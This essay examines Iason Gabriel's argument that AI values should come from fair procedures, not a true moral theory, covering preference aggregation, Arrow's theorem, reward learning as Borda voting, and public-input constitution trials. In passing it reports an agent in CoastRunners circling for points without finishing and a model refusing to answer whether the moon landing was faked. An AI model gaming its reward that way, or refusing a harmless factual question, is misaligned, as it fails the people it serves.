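# Iason Gabriel's Social Choice Route to Settling the Values AI Should Follow

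## Why Gabriel looks for a fair procedure and not a true morality

AI alignment means making an AI system act according to chosen human aims, values or principles. Most research on it concerns how engineers can get a system to follow a goal reliably. A smaller literature is about which goals or principles to choose when the people the system affects disagree about right and wrong. Gabriel (2020) took up that question in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, and later writers still argue with his framing of it.

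Iason Gabriel is a political theorist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He holds a doctorate from Oxford and worked for the United Nations in post-conflict environments for some years. In *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview with Lucas Perry about the paper, he said he wanted machine-learning researchers to see that the choice of values deserved study, and philosophers to see that AI did too. He bases his answer on a question political theorists have long asked about the state, which is how people with incompatible moral and religious convictions can live under it on fair terms, and he applies that question to AI.

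### How to build values in, and which ones

Gabriel splits alignment into a technical question and a normative one. The technical question is how to encode values or principles so that a system reliably does what it ought to do. The normative question is which values or principles to encode, and who has the right to decide.

Gabriel doubts that engineers can finish the technical work first and then add whatever values they like. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. This closely resembles act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. Rights fit less easily, because they forbid doing certain things to a person even when doing them would raise the total, and a system that learns by raising a total has no obvious place for such a limit. Part of this argument is dated, since developers can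 now train a language model on principles written in ordinary language, a technique known as constitutional AI.

A developer also cannot avoid the normative question by letting the system learn values from people. Somebody must still choose which people and which behaviour it learns from, and what people do or believe does not settle what they ought to do. Gabriel's example in the interview is the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which several million people chose whom a self-driving car should hit. He recalled that nearly everyone preferred fewer deaths, but that respondents in many parts of the world also valued rich people's lives above poor people's, a preference that a car trained on their answers would learn too.

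Writers on alignment still confuse the two questions. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) examine constitutional AI, the crowdsourcing of moral judgements, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. They conclude that none of these gives morally controversial outputs enough justification or political legitimacy, the standing a decision gains because the people it binds have actually authorised it. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, reply that these are techniques for putting norms into a system. A company could use any of them with norms chosen by a panel of philosophers or by a public vote. The reply seems right, and it leaves the normative question as Gabriel posed it.

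### Six things an AI system could follow

Before asking who should choose the values, Gabriel asks what kind of thing a system should follow at all. He considers six candidates.

- Instructions. A system that takes them literally repeats the story of King Midas. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent trained to maximise its score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.
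- Expressed intentions. These cure the literalism, but a person can intend something foolish or cruel. Intentions are also incomplete plans, with gaps exactly where a fast-moving system meets a situation that nobody foresaw.
- Revealed preferences, meaning those that a person's behaviour shows. People often choose what harms them or others.
- Informed preferences, meaning what a person would want if rational and well informed. A rational, well-informed person can still want to do harm, at least on David Hume's view of reason, and philosophers who reject that view disagree about which ends reason requires.
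- Interests, or what is objectively good for a person. People disagree less about these, since most accept that health, security and education belong on the list. But theft may serve the thief's interest, and a list of interests contains no rule for trading one person's against another's.
- Values, meaning what the system morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it.

In the interview, Gabriel uses the example of a film recommender to show how much the candidates differ. The recommender could serve the light material that a viewer clicks on now, or art-house films because the viewer wants to be the sort of person who enjoys them. It could offer cooking lessons because they would do the viewer good, or something on factory farming because the viewer ought to think about it.

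Gabriel settles on values, expressed as principles. These are general rules, backed by a value judgement, that govern what an AI system may or should do. A principle can combine the other candidates. John Stuart Mill's harm principle leaves people free to act as they wish until they harm someone else, and a similar rule could let users direct a system within fixed limits. Principles can also cover fairness between people, animals, future generations and the natural world. Gabriel does not think this commits anyone to objective moral facts, because in practice developers can only align a system with beliefs about value, whether or not such facts underlie those beliefs.

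### The argument against encoding the true theory

Some authors hope that philosophers will eventually identify the correct moral theory, perhaps after long reflection and with help from advanced AI, and that engineers can then build it into AI systems. Gabriel first objects that every major theory in the Western tradition either has strongly counterintuitive implications in some known situation or leaves too much undetermined, so it is very unlikely that any of them captures the whole truth. He is agnostic about what AI might one day contribute to moral philosophy. But in the interview he wondered how anyone would know they had found the true morality, given how many people have felt sure of it and gone on to do terrible things to others.

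Even if someone found the true moral theory and had good grounds for confidence in it, they would still have to convince everyone else. Evidence and argument alone would probably not be enough, because reasonable people keep holding different moral beliefs even after free discussion. Gabriel takes this point from the American philosopher John Rawls, who called it the fact of reasonable pluralism.

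Gabriel thinks the same difficulty rules out a popular compromise, in which a decision-maker assigns a probability to each moral theory and takes the action with the best expected moral value. Other people reasonably assign different probabilities, and the decision-maker would have to persuade them too. Steingrüber and Baum are more open to such rules, which might justify a choice of norms even when nobody knows which norms are correct. But they say this justification is only as strong as the case for the rule itself, and people can disagree about the rule.

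If persuasion fails and a developer encodes the theory anyway, the dissenters have to live by it. This is value imposition, in which some people build their values into a technology that governs others who reject them. Gabriel argues that with powerful technologies, it can become a form of domination. In the interview he also put us in the dissenters' place, asking how someone alive today who already had the true theory should treat the rest of us if we refused to accept it.

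So Gabriel asks whether people who disagree about morality have a fair way to decide what principles AI should follow, instead of asking which morality is true. He calls the problem of alignment, in this sense, "political not metaphysical".

Gabriel's argument depends mostly on the claim about imposition, which holds better for some systems than for others. Steingrüber and Baum imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. Users are not coerced if they can switch to another assistant or walk to the shop, but they are once that assistant becomes the standard way to shop. On this view, a market with several differently aligned systems would remove much of the problem without any collective decision about principles. Gabriel's wording is compatible with this, since he speaks of powerful technologies and allows that legitimacy may not matter for weaker ones. But a choice of systems protects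 only the people who make it, and not others whom the systems affect, such as a pedestrian in the path of a self-driving car.

### Three proposals and a list of tests

Gabriel offers three ways to find fair principles. First, people could look for an overlapping consensus, where they support the same principles for different moral or religious reasons. Human rights are the leading candidate for this. Second, they could ask what principles they would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, without knowing their own position or beliefs. Third, they could use social choice theory, which studies rules for combining individual rankings or votes into one collective decision. They could then either add up individual views by a fixed rule or debate and vote on principles.

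Gabriel recommends looking more closely at all three approaches and says that they can be combined in certain ways. But he treats the two versions of social choice differently. The paper's conclusion lists democratic processes among the ideas that deserve a closer look and leaves out adding up preferences. The short summary on DeepMind's website, *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), describes adding up preferences first and then calls democratic methods "more promising still".

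The paper also sets tests for any process people adopt. It should be procedurally fair, so that no party gains an arbitrary advantage, and concrete enough to produce detailed guidance. Its principles should last over time and leave few gaps. It should include the reasoned opinions of everyone willing to cooperate. And it should cope with widespread moral error, because past societies accepted serious injustices and ours may be doing the same.

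That last test is in tension with the others, because a process that takes in everyone's opinions and keeps its results stable will also keep any mistake that everyone shares. In a footnote to *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) ask what to say about the design of technology when a whole society is mistaken, and cite the philosopher Allen Buchanan's view that certain institutions and social practices can lower the risk. They also admit that talk of moral error assumes there is something to be wrong about. Gabriel has therefore not given up on moral truth, but he denies that knowing it would give anyone the authority to build it into machines that govern other people.

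### What a fair procedure takes for granted

Perry suggested to Gabriel that some religious fundamentalists might reject the whole project of aligning advanced AI as a kind of playing God. Gabriel replied that this might challenge his argument. Some people hold exclusionary beliefs and will not compromise, so even a successful pluralist project may have to impose values on them and, in a sense, dominate them. He tentatively justified overruling these people, but not other dissenters, by saying that a person is "entitled to non-domination, so long as you're prepared not to dominate other people". That condition rests on the moral equality of persons, which he called a deep moral claim that one might need to assert outright.

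The reply moves a little too fast. Someone can think that nobody should build such machines without wanting to dominate anyone, and a procedure for choosing AI principles has little to offer that person. The concession matters more for people who do reject equality. It makes explicit an assumption that was in the argument from the start, since the paper introduces its fair procedures as starting from the conviction that people are free and equal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, defenders of the idea that common rules must be acceptable to everyone they govern often derive it from the same conception of persons. Rawls knew that this left out people who see politics as a struggle to win the world for the whole truth. He wrote in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* that political liberalism "does not engage those who think this way".

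So Gabriel's argument cannot be neutral. In the interview he hoped that people could affirm it whatever they believed about the nature of morality, but nobody who denies that people are equals can affirm it. He also cannot object to every imposition of a contested moral belief, because the procedure itself imposes one. He can only object to imposing such beliefs on people who are ready to live with others on equal terms.

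Gabriel could support the premise of equality in two ways. First, he points out that many people, on reflection, endorse the value of every human life. But he also insists that a global consensus can be mistaken, and the Moral Machine answers about rich and poor suggest that this consensus is weaker than it appears. Second, he takes from the psychologist Joshua Greene the prudential argument that decent people with different moral beliefs end up fighting, so even a sceptic about morality has reason to agree on common terms, though a group strong enough to win the fight has much less reason to do so.

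Even so, this objection only partly weakens Gabriel's argument. Steingrüber and Baum ask how someone too uncertain to pick a moral theory can be sure that coercion is wrong, but they also suggest an answer, which is that people are more certain of some moral claims than of others. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, makes a related point using seat belts. A designer can be unsure whether a law should require them and still be confident about the right way to settle the dispute. She adds that every design involves some contentious moral choice that the designer must make without full agreement or certainty, so it is useful to compare how much each choice risks.

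By that measure, Gabriel's approach does fairly well against the plan he rejects. Moral equality is a much smaller assumption than a complete moral theory, and the usual forms of utilitarianism and Kantianism already contain some version of it. Robinson herself thinks that treating people's disagreement as evidence about the moral truth could carry less risk in some cases, depending on the quality of the information, so she does not conclude that fair compromise is better.

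Gabriel has since stated the premise of equality openly. In a later essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Gabriel argues that egalitarian norms of justice apply to AI in certain uses and demand particular attention to its effect on the worst-off. In *A Matter of Principle*, Gabriel and Keeling argue that the operation of AI systems must be justified to the people they affect, and that principles from fair processes can provide that justification. Neither work will persuade someone who rejects equality, but neither relies on the neutrality that the earlier argument lacked.

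### Too specific, or not specific enough

An early reader on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, distrusted the turn to principles for a different reason. In a post that shared the paper's title, *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, the reader admitted to having only skimmed the paper but suspected Gabriel of picking a method for aggregating human preferences in more detail than was safe. The reader thought nobody had enough confidence to make such a choice.

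This is wrong as an account of Gabriel, who picks no method, criticises aggregation at length, and warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality. It works better as a warning to anyone who tries to carry out his programme. His tests require guidance that is detailed, lasting and nearly complete, so a process that passed them would commit a powerful system to quite specific guidance that could turn out to be mistaken.

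Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, raises the opposite problem, that general principles rarely determine how they should be applied. Razeghi cites findings that the stated principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial portion of the preference judgements people label for AI systems. The system then has to interpret the principles, and many of its interpretations appear only in its responses once it is in use. This is probably the harder problem for Gabriel, because a public could agree on principles by a perfectly fair process and still have no say in how the system interprets them.

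## Adding up individual preferences

If the public has no say in how an AI system interprets written principles, one response is to do without them. In the aggregating version of social choice, the system collects people's ethical preferences and combines them as it acts, so that each decision follows from what people want at the time. Gabriel suggests borrowing a method for combining preferences from welfare economics, which studies how individual well-being relates to collective well-being. He adds that such a method would also be needed for coherent extrapolated volition, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

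Under this scheme, nobody has to pick a morality for everyone else, and the system's behaviour changes as people's views change. But Gabriel thinks it faces formidable obstacles, starting with the preferences themselves.

### What preferences contain

People want things that harm them because they lack information, are addicted, or care too little about their own future. They also have preferences about how other people live, including strangers' sexuality, and some people want others to suffer. If an AI system automatically counts all these preferences, disapproval and malice become reasons for it to act. People also adapt to deprivation. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that someone with few opportunities and little hope may be more easily reconciled to having little. A system that serves such a person's preferences will give them less than it gives someone who grew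 up expecting more.

Maximising total satisfaction raises a further problem, because the total does not depend on how satisfaction is distributed. A policy that delights ninety people and ruins ten can produce a higher total than one that leaves all hundred fairly content.

Gabriel allows that designers could add principles of equity, or count only ethical preferences or informed desires. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which Gabriel co-wrote, discusses economists' proposals to exclude choices made under addiction or to correct for bias. Someone must decide which conditions disqualify a choice and what counts as full information, and the preferences themselves don't settle either question. For example, a person who puts career above family gives the same ranking whether the reason is ambition or social pressure. Filtering preferences therefore brings back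 the contested value judgements that adding them up was meant to avoid.

### Three decisions that come first

Designers could not add up even perfect preferences straight away. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that they must first settle standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). Designers cannot leave these decisions to the AI, because the answers determine how it would work anything out. Democracies have the same problem when they vote on who may vote. In the United States, for example, women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

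Baum's examples show how much each decision can affect the result. About a quarter of humanity is under fifteen, and leaving children out would tilt the result towards older people's attitudes. Future generations could vastly outnumber the living, and so could copies of an AI system if such systems had standing. On measurement, Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value future gains and losses relative to present ones. The annual discount rates ranged from minus 6 per cent to infinity, and much of the spread seemed to come from differences in the researchers' methods. Similarly, if an environmentalist drives fast, a self-driving car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that followed her stated preferences about how it should drive would save energy.

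Gabriel illustrates aggregation with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from whoever talked to it. A small group talked to it a great deal, and it began to repeat their vulgarities. Giving each person one vote might have prevented that, but it can also let a majority override a minority's rights.

Each decision also gives someone a chance to rig the outcome. Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024) lists ways to do it, such as counting only allies' values or asking loaded questions. In his most extreme case, an AI system follows the values of everyone currently alive, which gives people a motive to kill those who disagree with them.

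Baum concludes that social choice can at most reduce how far designers impose their own views. This is a real problem for the aggregating version, but hardly a reason to prefer a fixed moral theory, since a utilitarian designer also has to decide whether future people and AI systems count. Baum accepts this, and thinks decisions about who counts can matter more than whether designers use social choice.

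### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

Gabriel notes that people's preferences are often inconsistent. They prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or change their answer when someone rewords the question. But even if designers have settled who counts and everyone has given a clear and consistent ranking, the group's combined preferences can still be inconsistent.

Suppose three groups of equal size rank three principles, the first A-B-C, the second B-C-A and the third C-A-B. A beats B by two to one, because the first and third groups prefer it. B beats C by the same margin with the support of the first and second groups, and C beats A with the support of the second and third. Whichever principle the system follows, two-thirds of the people would prefer a particular alternative. Holding the votes in sequence doesn't help, because the order then decides the winner. If A faces B first and the winner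 faces C, C wins, but if B faces C first and the winner faces A, A wins.

The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), he asked for a procedure that turns individual rankings into a collective one and meets these conditions:

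- It works for any combination of coherent individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- No single person's strict preferences always prevail.
- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they put any third option.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no procedure meets all five.

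If AI values are chosen by adding up individual preferences, this result means that designers can't apply a neutral formula to every possible set of rankings without giving up some reasonable requirement. Gabriel uses it to make roughly this point. The result doesn't show that every method of combining views is arbitrary or that all are equally bad, and it applies equally to people voting on written principles. There are also at least three ways to avoid the problem.

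The first is to collect more than rankings. Arrow left out how strongly people prefer one option to another because he saw no meaningful way to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's. Sen later extended the framework to include such information, and people can also grade the options. Baum points out that strength of preference could break a cycle if, say, two of the groups barely care about B versus C and the third cares a lot. But someone then has to compare how strongly different people feel, and some people hold values that they refuse to trade for anything. If one person thinks heavy pollution should be absolutely forbidden and another thinks limits on driving should be, the system has to combine two infinitely strong, opposing preferences.

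People may also disagree only in restricted ways. Suppose the options lie along a line, say from the most cautious AI system to the most permissive, and everyone likes options less the further they are from their own favourite on either side. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting then yields a proper ranking. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that no arrangement along a line fits all three rankings in the cycle above. Moral disagreement probably has more than one dimension, so designers cannot rely on Black's result. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Liu and colleagues that, for general preferences, the probability of a cycle approaches one as the number of people giving feedback grows. How often cycles occur in practice depends on how people's preferences are distributed.

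The third way out is a lottery. A system could follow each principle in the cycle a third of the time, and no alternative would beat that mixture on average. This seems easier to accept for a chatbot's answers than for moral principles, where it would mean treating identical cases differently by chance.

### Training on human feedback already aggregates

Developers routinely train chatbots on human feedback, and where people disagree about the answers, the training has to combine their views somehow, even if the developers didn't set out to use social choice. Baum wrote in 2024 that AI systems built on social choice were uncommon and mostly for research, which is true of systems designed to use it.

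Annotators see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a program that gives any answer a numerical score, and then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring answer *y* to answer *z* depends only on the difference between their scores:

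P(*y* beats *z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(*y*) − r(*z*)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, and an answer that leads by one point has a chance of about 73 per cent. Developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. This makes sense if all annotators are trying to identify the same best answer and occasionally make mistakes. If they want different things, the method still combines their conflicting preferences into a single ranking.

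Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey what is known about that ranking. Under ideal conditions, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can score each answer independently of the others, it is the ranking given by the Borda rule, an eighteenth-century voting method. With three options, a voter's first choice gets two points, the second one point and the last none, so an option's total is the number of head-to-head comparisons it wins across all voters.

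At the best fit, the share of comparisons the model predicts an answer will win must equal the share the answer actually wins, because otherwise changing the answer's score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted share, so the scores rank the answers by their actual shares, which is the Borda order.

This can overrule a majority. Suppose 51 people rank three answers X-Y-Z and 49 rank them Y-Z-X.

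| Answer | Borda score | Share of comparisons won | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 51 × 2 = 102 | 51% | 2 |
| Y | 51 × 1 + 49 × 2 = 149 | 74.5% | 1 |
| Z | 49 × 1 = 49 | 24.5% | 0 |

X beats both Y and Z by 51 to 49, yet Y gets the highest reward by a wide margin. The Borda rule also breaks Arrow's last condition. If the 49 changed their ranking to Y-X-Z, X would win with 151 points to Y's 149, even though nobody had changed their mind about which of X and Y is better.

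Y may well be the better choice here, since nobody ranks it last and 49 people rank X last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable answers, and report the classic complaint that it rewards blandness. Choosing between these outcomes by accident seems hard to defend. Before training, many developers replace the annotators' split votes with the majority's verdict, treating the minority's votes as noise. According to Halpern and colleagues, reward learning then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In the example, replacing the split votes changes the winner from Y to X.

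Training on feedback differs somewhat from the system Gabriel had in mind, because developers gather the judgements in advance and the judgements are about particular answers. But it still involves all three of Baum's decisions, which developers often make without noticing. On standing, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a system trained on labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors does not optimise society's preferences.

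### Three failures and their repairs

Adding a near-duplicate answer can change the result. In the example, suppose Z is a clumsier paraphrase of Y. With only X and Y in the pool, X wins by 51 to 49. Adding Z lets Y overtake X, because Y wins every comparison with Z. Language models produce paraphrases in bulk, so an answer's score can depend on how many variants of each answer the developers happened to sample. Procaccia and colleagues, whose work the survey covers, propose giving less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, and they prove that adding a near-copy then barely changes the other scores. Their proof assumes that almost identical answers win at almost identical rates, so it does not cover a paraphrase that everyone rates below the original. Anyone using the method also has to decide when two answers count as close.

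Unlike the Borda rule, a trained reward model can violate unanimity by ranking an answer below one that everybody likes less. A reward model has to score answers it has never seen, so it calculates scores from features that answers share and cannot adjust each answer's score separately. Suppose, as a crude example, that a model scores answers by length alone. Annotators usually prefer the shorter answer, but all of them prefer one slightly longer answer because it includes a safety warning. The model learns to favor shorter answers, so it ranks the longer one lower. Ge and colleagues proved that such reversals can occur for a broad family of training methods when scores are a weighted sum of fixed features, and Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to richer models. The proofs do not show how common the reversals are. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) examines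 how to enforce conditions of this kind.

The third failure is the loss of information about how strongly people feel. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but anyone who cares about equality would choose the first. If each person makes a single comparison, the votes split evenly, just as they would if everyone were indifferent. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people in the population and their proportions. Developers could then optimise for their chosen balance between total value and equality. How long people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

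Maximal lotteries do without scores. The system picks its answers at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other mixture of answers would beat this one in an average majority comparison. In the A-B-C cycle, each option gets a probability of one third. Nash learning from human feedback trains language models towards this result. If people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, it also has the best possible worst-case guarantee for total welfare, up to small terms, among methods that use one anonymous comparison per person. But slightly altered copies of an answer can still shift the lottery. And when one option beats every other, the lottery chooses it every time. In the example with 51 and 49 people, that option is X, so almost half the population always gets the answer it likes least.

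### How much of Gabriel's case survives

The repairs help most with Gabriel's complaint about distribution. Two comparisons per person provide information that a fairer rule would need, and Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show how to use it in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They maximise total welfare subject to a floor for each person, such as being no worse off than if the system had chosen between the answers at random. They tested this on 2,387 annotators' preferences about chatbot answers. Some people fell below that floor both when the system simply maximised total welfare and when it learned from pooled feedback. With the floor in place, nobody did, but average welfare fell as the floor rose because protecting a few people lowered welfare for the rest. Gabriel thought this kind of equity principle might help, and engineers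 can calculate it if a fixed set of features captures what people care about.

Gabriel's argument from impossibility theorems is also somewhat weaker, because lotteries deal with cycles in group preferences, and using information beyond rankings avoids Arrow's starting assumption, though it requires comparing how strongly different people hold their preferences. Individuals' inconsistent preferences remain a problem. Pooling many judgements should cancel out random errors, but it will not correct a bias that the wording of a question produces in everyone.

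Better measurement does not solve the problem of harmful, malicious and adapted preferences, and could make it worse. A system that records intensity gives more weight to someone who hates a minority fiercely than to someone who mildly dislikes it. It may also record only a weak wish for improvement from a person who has stopped hoping for any. Welfare floors have the same weakness because they measure welfare by people's own preferences, so someone who has learned to want very little will easily meet them. To correct for this, designers would need a view of what people are owed that does not come from those people's preferences.

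They would also need someone with the authority to apply it. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their method concentrates power in whoever sets the weights and the floors. They add that pooling feedback already sets weights implicitly, through the choice of annotators. They leave open who should make these decisions.

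## Debating and voting on principles for AI

In the democratic version of social choice, the people an AI system affects choose its principles by discussing the options and voting. They can hear objections and change their minds before they vote. Designers then build the system to follow the result, and nobody adds up preferences while it runs.

The public can't vote on every rule an AI system uses. Gabriel takes an answer from Mahendra Prasad's *Social Choice and the Value Alignment Problem* (2018), which sorts the rules into tiers of authority. Low-level rules help a system carry out particular goals, and people may delegate writing them. The top tier is the AI constitution, which sets the system's fundamental goals, behaviour and internal governance, and it needs a stronger form of endorsement. For an assistant that gives legal information, the constitution might cover whether the assistant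 may refuse to help one side of a dispute, while its makers could decide how it formats citations.

The division works less well when a low-level rule contains a moral choice. If a constitution requires impartiality, the people who choose which news sources the system trusts will decide much of what impartiality means. Voting only on the top tier therefore does not remove Razeghi's problem of interpretation.

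### Reasons to vote

The first of Gabriel's four reasons for voting is that groups often make better decisions than individuals. People usually support this claim with Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with one right answer, and each independently has a 60 per cent chance of getting it right. The majority will then be right about 98 per cent of the time, and a larger electorate will be right even more often.

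Steingrüber and Kevin Baum doubt that this helps much. Real voters influence one another and are not always more likely to be right than wrong. Some versions of the theorem make weaker assumptions, but someone would have to show that those assumptions hold for votes about AI. A panel of moral experts could also appeal to the theorem. And the theorem presupposes a correct answer, which fits badly with a case for democracy that starts from doubt about whether a correct answer exists.

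Two of Gabriel's other reasons for voting apply regardless of how good the result is. Majority voting respects autonomy, because more people tend to end up living under rules they have endorsed, and it treats people as equals by giving each of them one vote.

His last reason is legitimacy. A principle can be justified by good arguments without anyone having authorised it. Someone who designs a fair parking scheme for their street has no standing to tow the neighbours' cars, but they might if the residents adopted the scheme. Gabriel thinks active endorsement makes principles binding in a way they otherwise would not be, and that systems making decisions on a national or international scale may need that endorsement.

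In the Future of Life Institute interview, Gabriel imagined people meeting in national parliaments or global forums to legislate principles for AI. He called this very promising and probably necessary for powerful systems. But he worried that such bodies are so driven by real-world politics, including national interests, that they might produce worse ideals than people would choose impartially.

This worry is hard to combine with the argument from legitimacy, because political bargaining may distort the principles but is also how actual people give or withhold their consent. If the best principles lose the vote, they are still well justified, but nobody has authorised them. Gabriel wants ideals to guide politics, and they can do so as proposals, though someone still has to win support for them.

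### A trial with a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried out public input together with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that experiments with ways for the public to shape AI. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe this work in *Collective Constitutional AI*.

They recruited 1,002 US adults who were representative by age, gender, income and geography. The survey company's tools did not let them do the same for race. They also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

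Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of which came from principles in Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive material, along with requests they thought a constitution could not implement, such as for the AI to report illegal activity. This left 275 statements.

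To choose among the statements, the organisers used a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, estimated the share of each group that agreed with a statement, and multiplied the two shares. Suppose 95 per cent of a group of 200 people agree with a statement, but only half of a group of 100 do. Overall support is 80 per cent, but the score is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. The lowest score among the selected statements was 0.723, so this one would have been rejected. A statement can reach 0.723 only if at least 72 per cent of each group agrees.

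*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule, which understates how much agreement the process required. But the score protects only the groups that the software finds. If a minority makes up a tenth of each of two groups, and all its members oppose a principle that everyone else supports, the principle scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and goes into the constitution.

The organisers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for training. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They trained one model on this public constitution and another on Anthropic's own, and kept everything else the same. About half the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public constitution emphasised objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more, and more often described what the AI should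 do than what it should avoid.

The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people who talked to them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

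On political questions, however, the public model declined to give an opinion more often, so its answers matched those of Americans slightly less well, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. This illustrates how voting on principles differs from adding up preferences. A system that added up the participants' political opinions would have tried to reproduce them, but the participants had voted for an AI that stays impartial.

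The trial tested voting much more than debate. Participants could submit statements but not discuss them, and they saw no examples of how a principle would change a model's answers. Huang and colleagues were encouraged by how little participants disagreed. On the median statement, the gap between the shares agreeing and disagreeing was 75 percentage points. Some of that agreement probably arose because the statements were so general, since few people oppose respect or honesty. The researchers note that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to implement it.

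### What the organisers decided

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they made many decisions themselves. They chose the country, the opening statements, the grounds for removing a statement and the scoring rule. They gave every selected principle the same weight, although some probably mattered more to people than others, and left the model to handle conflicts between principles.

They also chose the cut-off, adding the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, because Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 and they wanted to compare the two models. They acknowledge that this number had no true reference point. A shorter constitution would have kept only the most widely supported ideas, and a longer one would have included more contested ones.

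Voting and deliberation both need candidate principles to start with. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) work on how to get them from very large numbers of people. Their method uses a language model to turn written comments into principles, then groups similar ones, summarises each group and keeps those that score best. The comments include general statements about how AI should behave and reasons for preferring one answer to another.

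Annotators' written reasons help because the same choice can have several explanations. In one example, an annotator preferred the longer of two replies to a nonsensical message and wrote that the shorter one seemed snarky and dismissive. Without that reason, the choice would look like a preference for detail. Participants preferred the resulting constitution to one inferred from choices alone, both for themselves and for general use. The method could put many more people's concerns on a ballot, but a language model does the merging and rewording that Anthropic's organisers did by hand, and its choices may be harder to spot.

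### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI asked over 1,000 people worldwide how models should behave and compared their views with the Model Spec. The participants largely agreed with it, and OpenAI made some changes where they disagreed. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) puts the agreement at 80 per cent and says that participants had more than 50 countries of origin. According to Longterm Wiki, OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals, adopted some, deferred others, and set the rest aside for reasons of principle or feasibility.

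This survey reached far more countries than Anthropic's trial, but it gave participants a smaller role. Anthropic's participants wrote many of the principles themselves, whereas OpenAI used people's views to check a document it had already written and decided which objections to accept. The high level of agreement is hard to interpret, because people can accept most of a document even if they would have written a very different one. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a public feedback mechanism, which seems about right.

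### Choosing a constitution as an election

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (May 2026), Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues criticised the process behind Anthropic's trial because it "provides no formal guarantees" and does not draw on established results from social choice theory. A formal guarantee is a proof that a voting rule always has a certain property, such as never leaving a large group of like-minded voters with nothing.

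The criticism is fair, because the organisers fixed the number of ideas in advance and that number determined the required score. Every principle in the trial had strong support in both groups, but only because the participants agreed on so much. In a more divided population, the same procedure would have filled the 95 places with principles that one group disliked.

Bachmann and colleagues suggest treating the choice of a constitution as a multi-winner election, in which voters choose several winners instead of one. The candidates are values, and the winning set is the constitution. Theorists have studied such elections in detail and know which voting rules have which properties.

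Suppose 100 people are choosing ten principles. Sixty approve of one list of ten, and the other forty approve of a completely different list of ten. If the ten principles with the most votes win, they all come from the first list. A proportional rule would select six from the first list and four from the second. Group-aware consensus would give all twenty principles a score of zero if the software put the sixty and the forty in separate groups, because no principle has support in both.

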